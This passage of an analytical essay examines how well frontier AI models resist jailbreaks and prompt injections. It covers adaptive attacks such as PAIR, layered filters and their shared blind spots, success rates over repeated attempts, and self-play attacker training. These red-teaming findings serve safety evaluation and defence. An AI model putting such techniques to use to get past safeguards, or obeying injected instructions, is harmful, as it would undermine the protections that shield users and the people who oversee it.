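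Other tests show a similar gap between familiar attacks and ones that adapt. In *aiXamine*, Gemini 3 scored about 95 on each of two sets of direct jailbreaks but 20 against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts based on the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard because of the cost, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Even a perfect score may not last. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an AI coding agent that found no successful attacks, after which a researcher broke the agent in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

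Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5 before its strong result on FAR.AI's leaderboard. In June 2026, days after the model's release, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1 after the problem had been addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak. So a model that resists more than a thousand combinations of known tricks may recently have had a serious weakness of another kind. The repair took less than three weeks and did not require a more capable model.

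*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses newly generated prompt injections based on real attacks. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has broken. The company has an interest in showing that models are unsafe, but the result is what one would expect if robustness training generalises only partly.

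### The model and the filters around it

When someone fails to jailbreak a commercial system, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the request or the answer. This matters because the scaling argument is about the model's own understanding, and a filter could make a system robust even if the model were as easy to fool as before.

Several layers of defense can stop far more attacks than one. If three layers each let through one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. In practice the mistakes are often related, because an encoding that hides a request from one text filter may hide it from another. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity, which may reveal a harmful answer before the model has written it. They observe that the most robust systems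 they tested seem to result from more than a year of work on such layers.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent show the effect of filters. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them, according to figures quoted by Superalign. In the coding tests, the success rate was zero with or without safeguards, so the model resisted those attacks by itself. VentureBeat compared leading developers' disclosures and found that only Anthropic had published results both with and without safeguards. For other companies, outsiders usually can't tell how much of the robustness comes from the model itself.

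Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, to some trusted organisations without the public version's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on agents, Mythos 5 did about as well as the less capable Opus 4.8, but it achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product improved the model's handling of such requests without making it more capable.

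### The newest models

Independent tests from November 2026 still find ways to break the latest models, but a single attempt rarely works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often one attempt at a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

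In a public contest that Gray Swan held the same month with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

An attacker who can keep trying does much better than these figures suggest. If attempts were independent, the 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons would become about 76% after 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older results in which strong prompt injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so some cases evidently resisted even repeated attacks.

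Robustness also depends heavily on the kind of attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in the company's October tests but 97.13% of those hidden in outside material, or about one failure in 10,000 compared with one in 35. An agent that reads emails and web pages is exposed mainly to the hidden injections.

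### Does capability make robustness cheap?

Defenders of the scaling argument can reasonably reply to the GPT‑Red results that the method works only because both the attacker and the target are capable. A weak attacker could not write a convincing search result containing a false line of reasoning, and a weak target could not learn to ignore it while finishing a difficult task. OpenAI also built much of the training from tasks it already used to improve ordinary capabilities, so the supply of realistic practice grows as models become more capable. OpenAI hopes that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then make the next model more robust. If so, robustness may still require dedicated work, but much of that work could become automatic.

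Greater capability could also make filters more effective. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity can use any information it contains about a request, including that the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer it.

This reply supports the middle version of the argument but not the strong version, because GPT‑Red could still break GPT-5.5 even though ordinary training had already made that model highly capable.

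The work has also taken a lot of compute so far. OpenAI describes GPT‑Red as the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. A company that trains leading models can afford this, and it can reuse the attacker for later models. But the low price of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a company able to build an advanced model will not necessarily protect it well.

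Attackers can use the same methods. OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red private, but the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone could train a specialised attacker from an open model, although few could match OpenAI's compute. Timm and colleagues cite research finding that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so successful attacks may also become more valuable. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he expects this to continue.

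Researchers could measure how much capability helps by giving models of different capability the same self-play training, then attacking each with a newly trained adversary. This would show whether more capable models need much less compute to become robust. Howe and colleagues came closest to this test with experiments on small models, in which the larger ones learned more from each attack but needed more compute overall.
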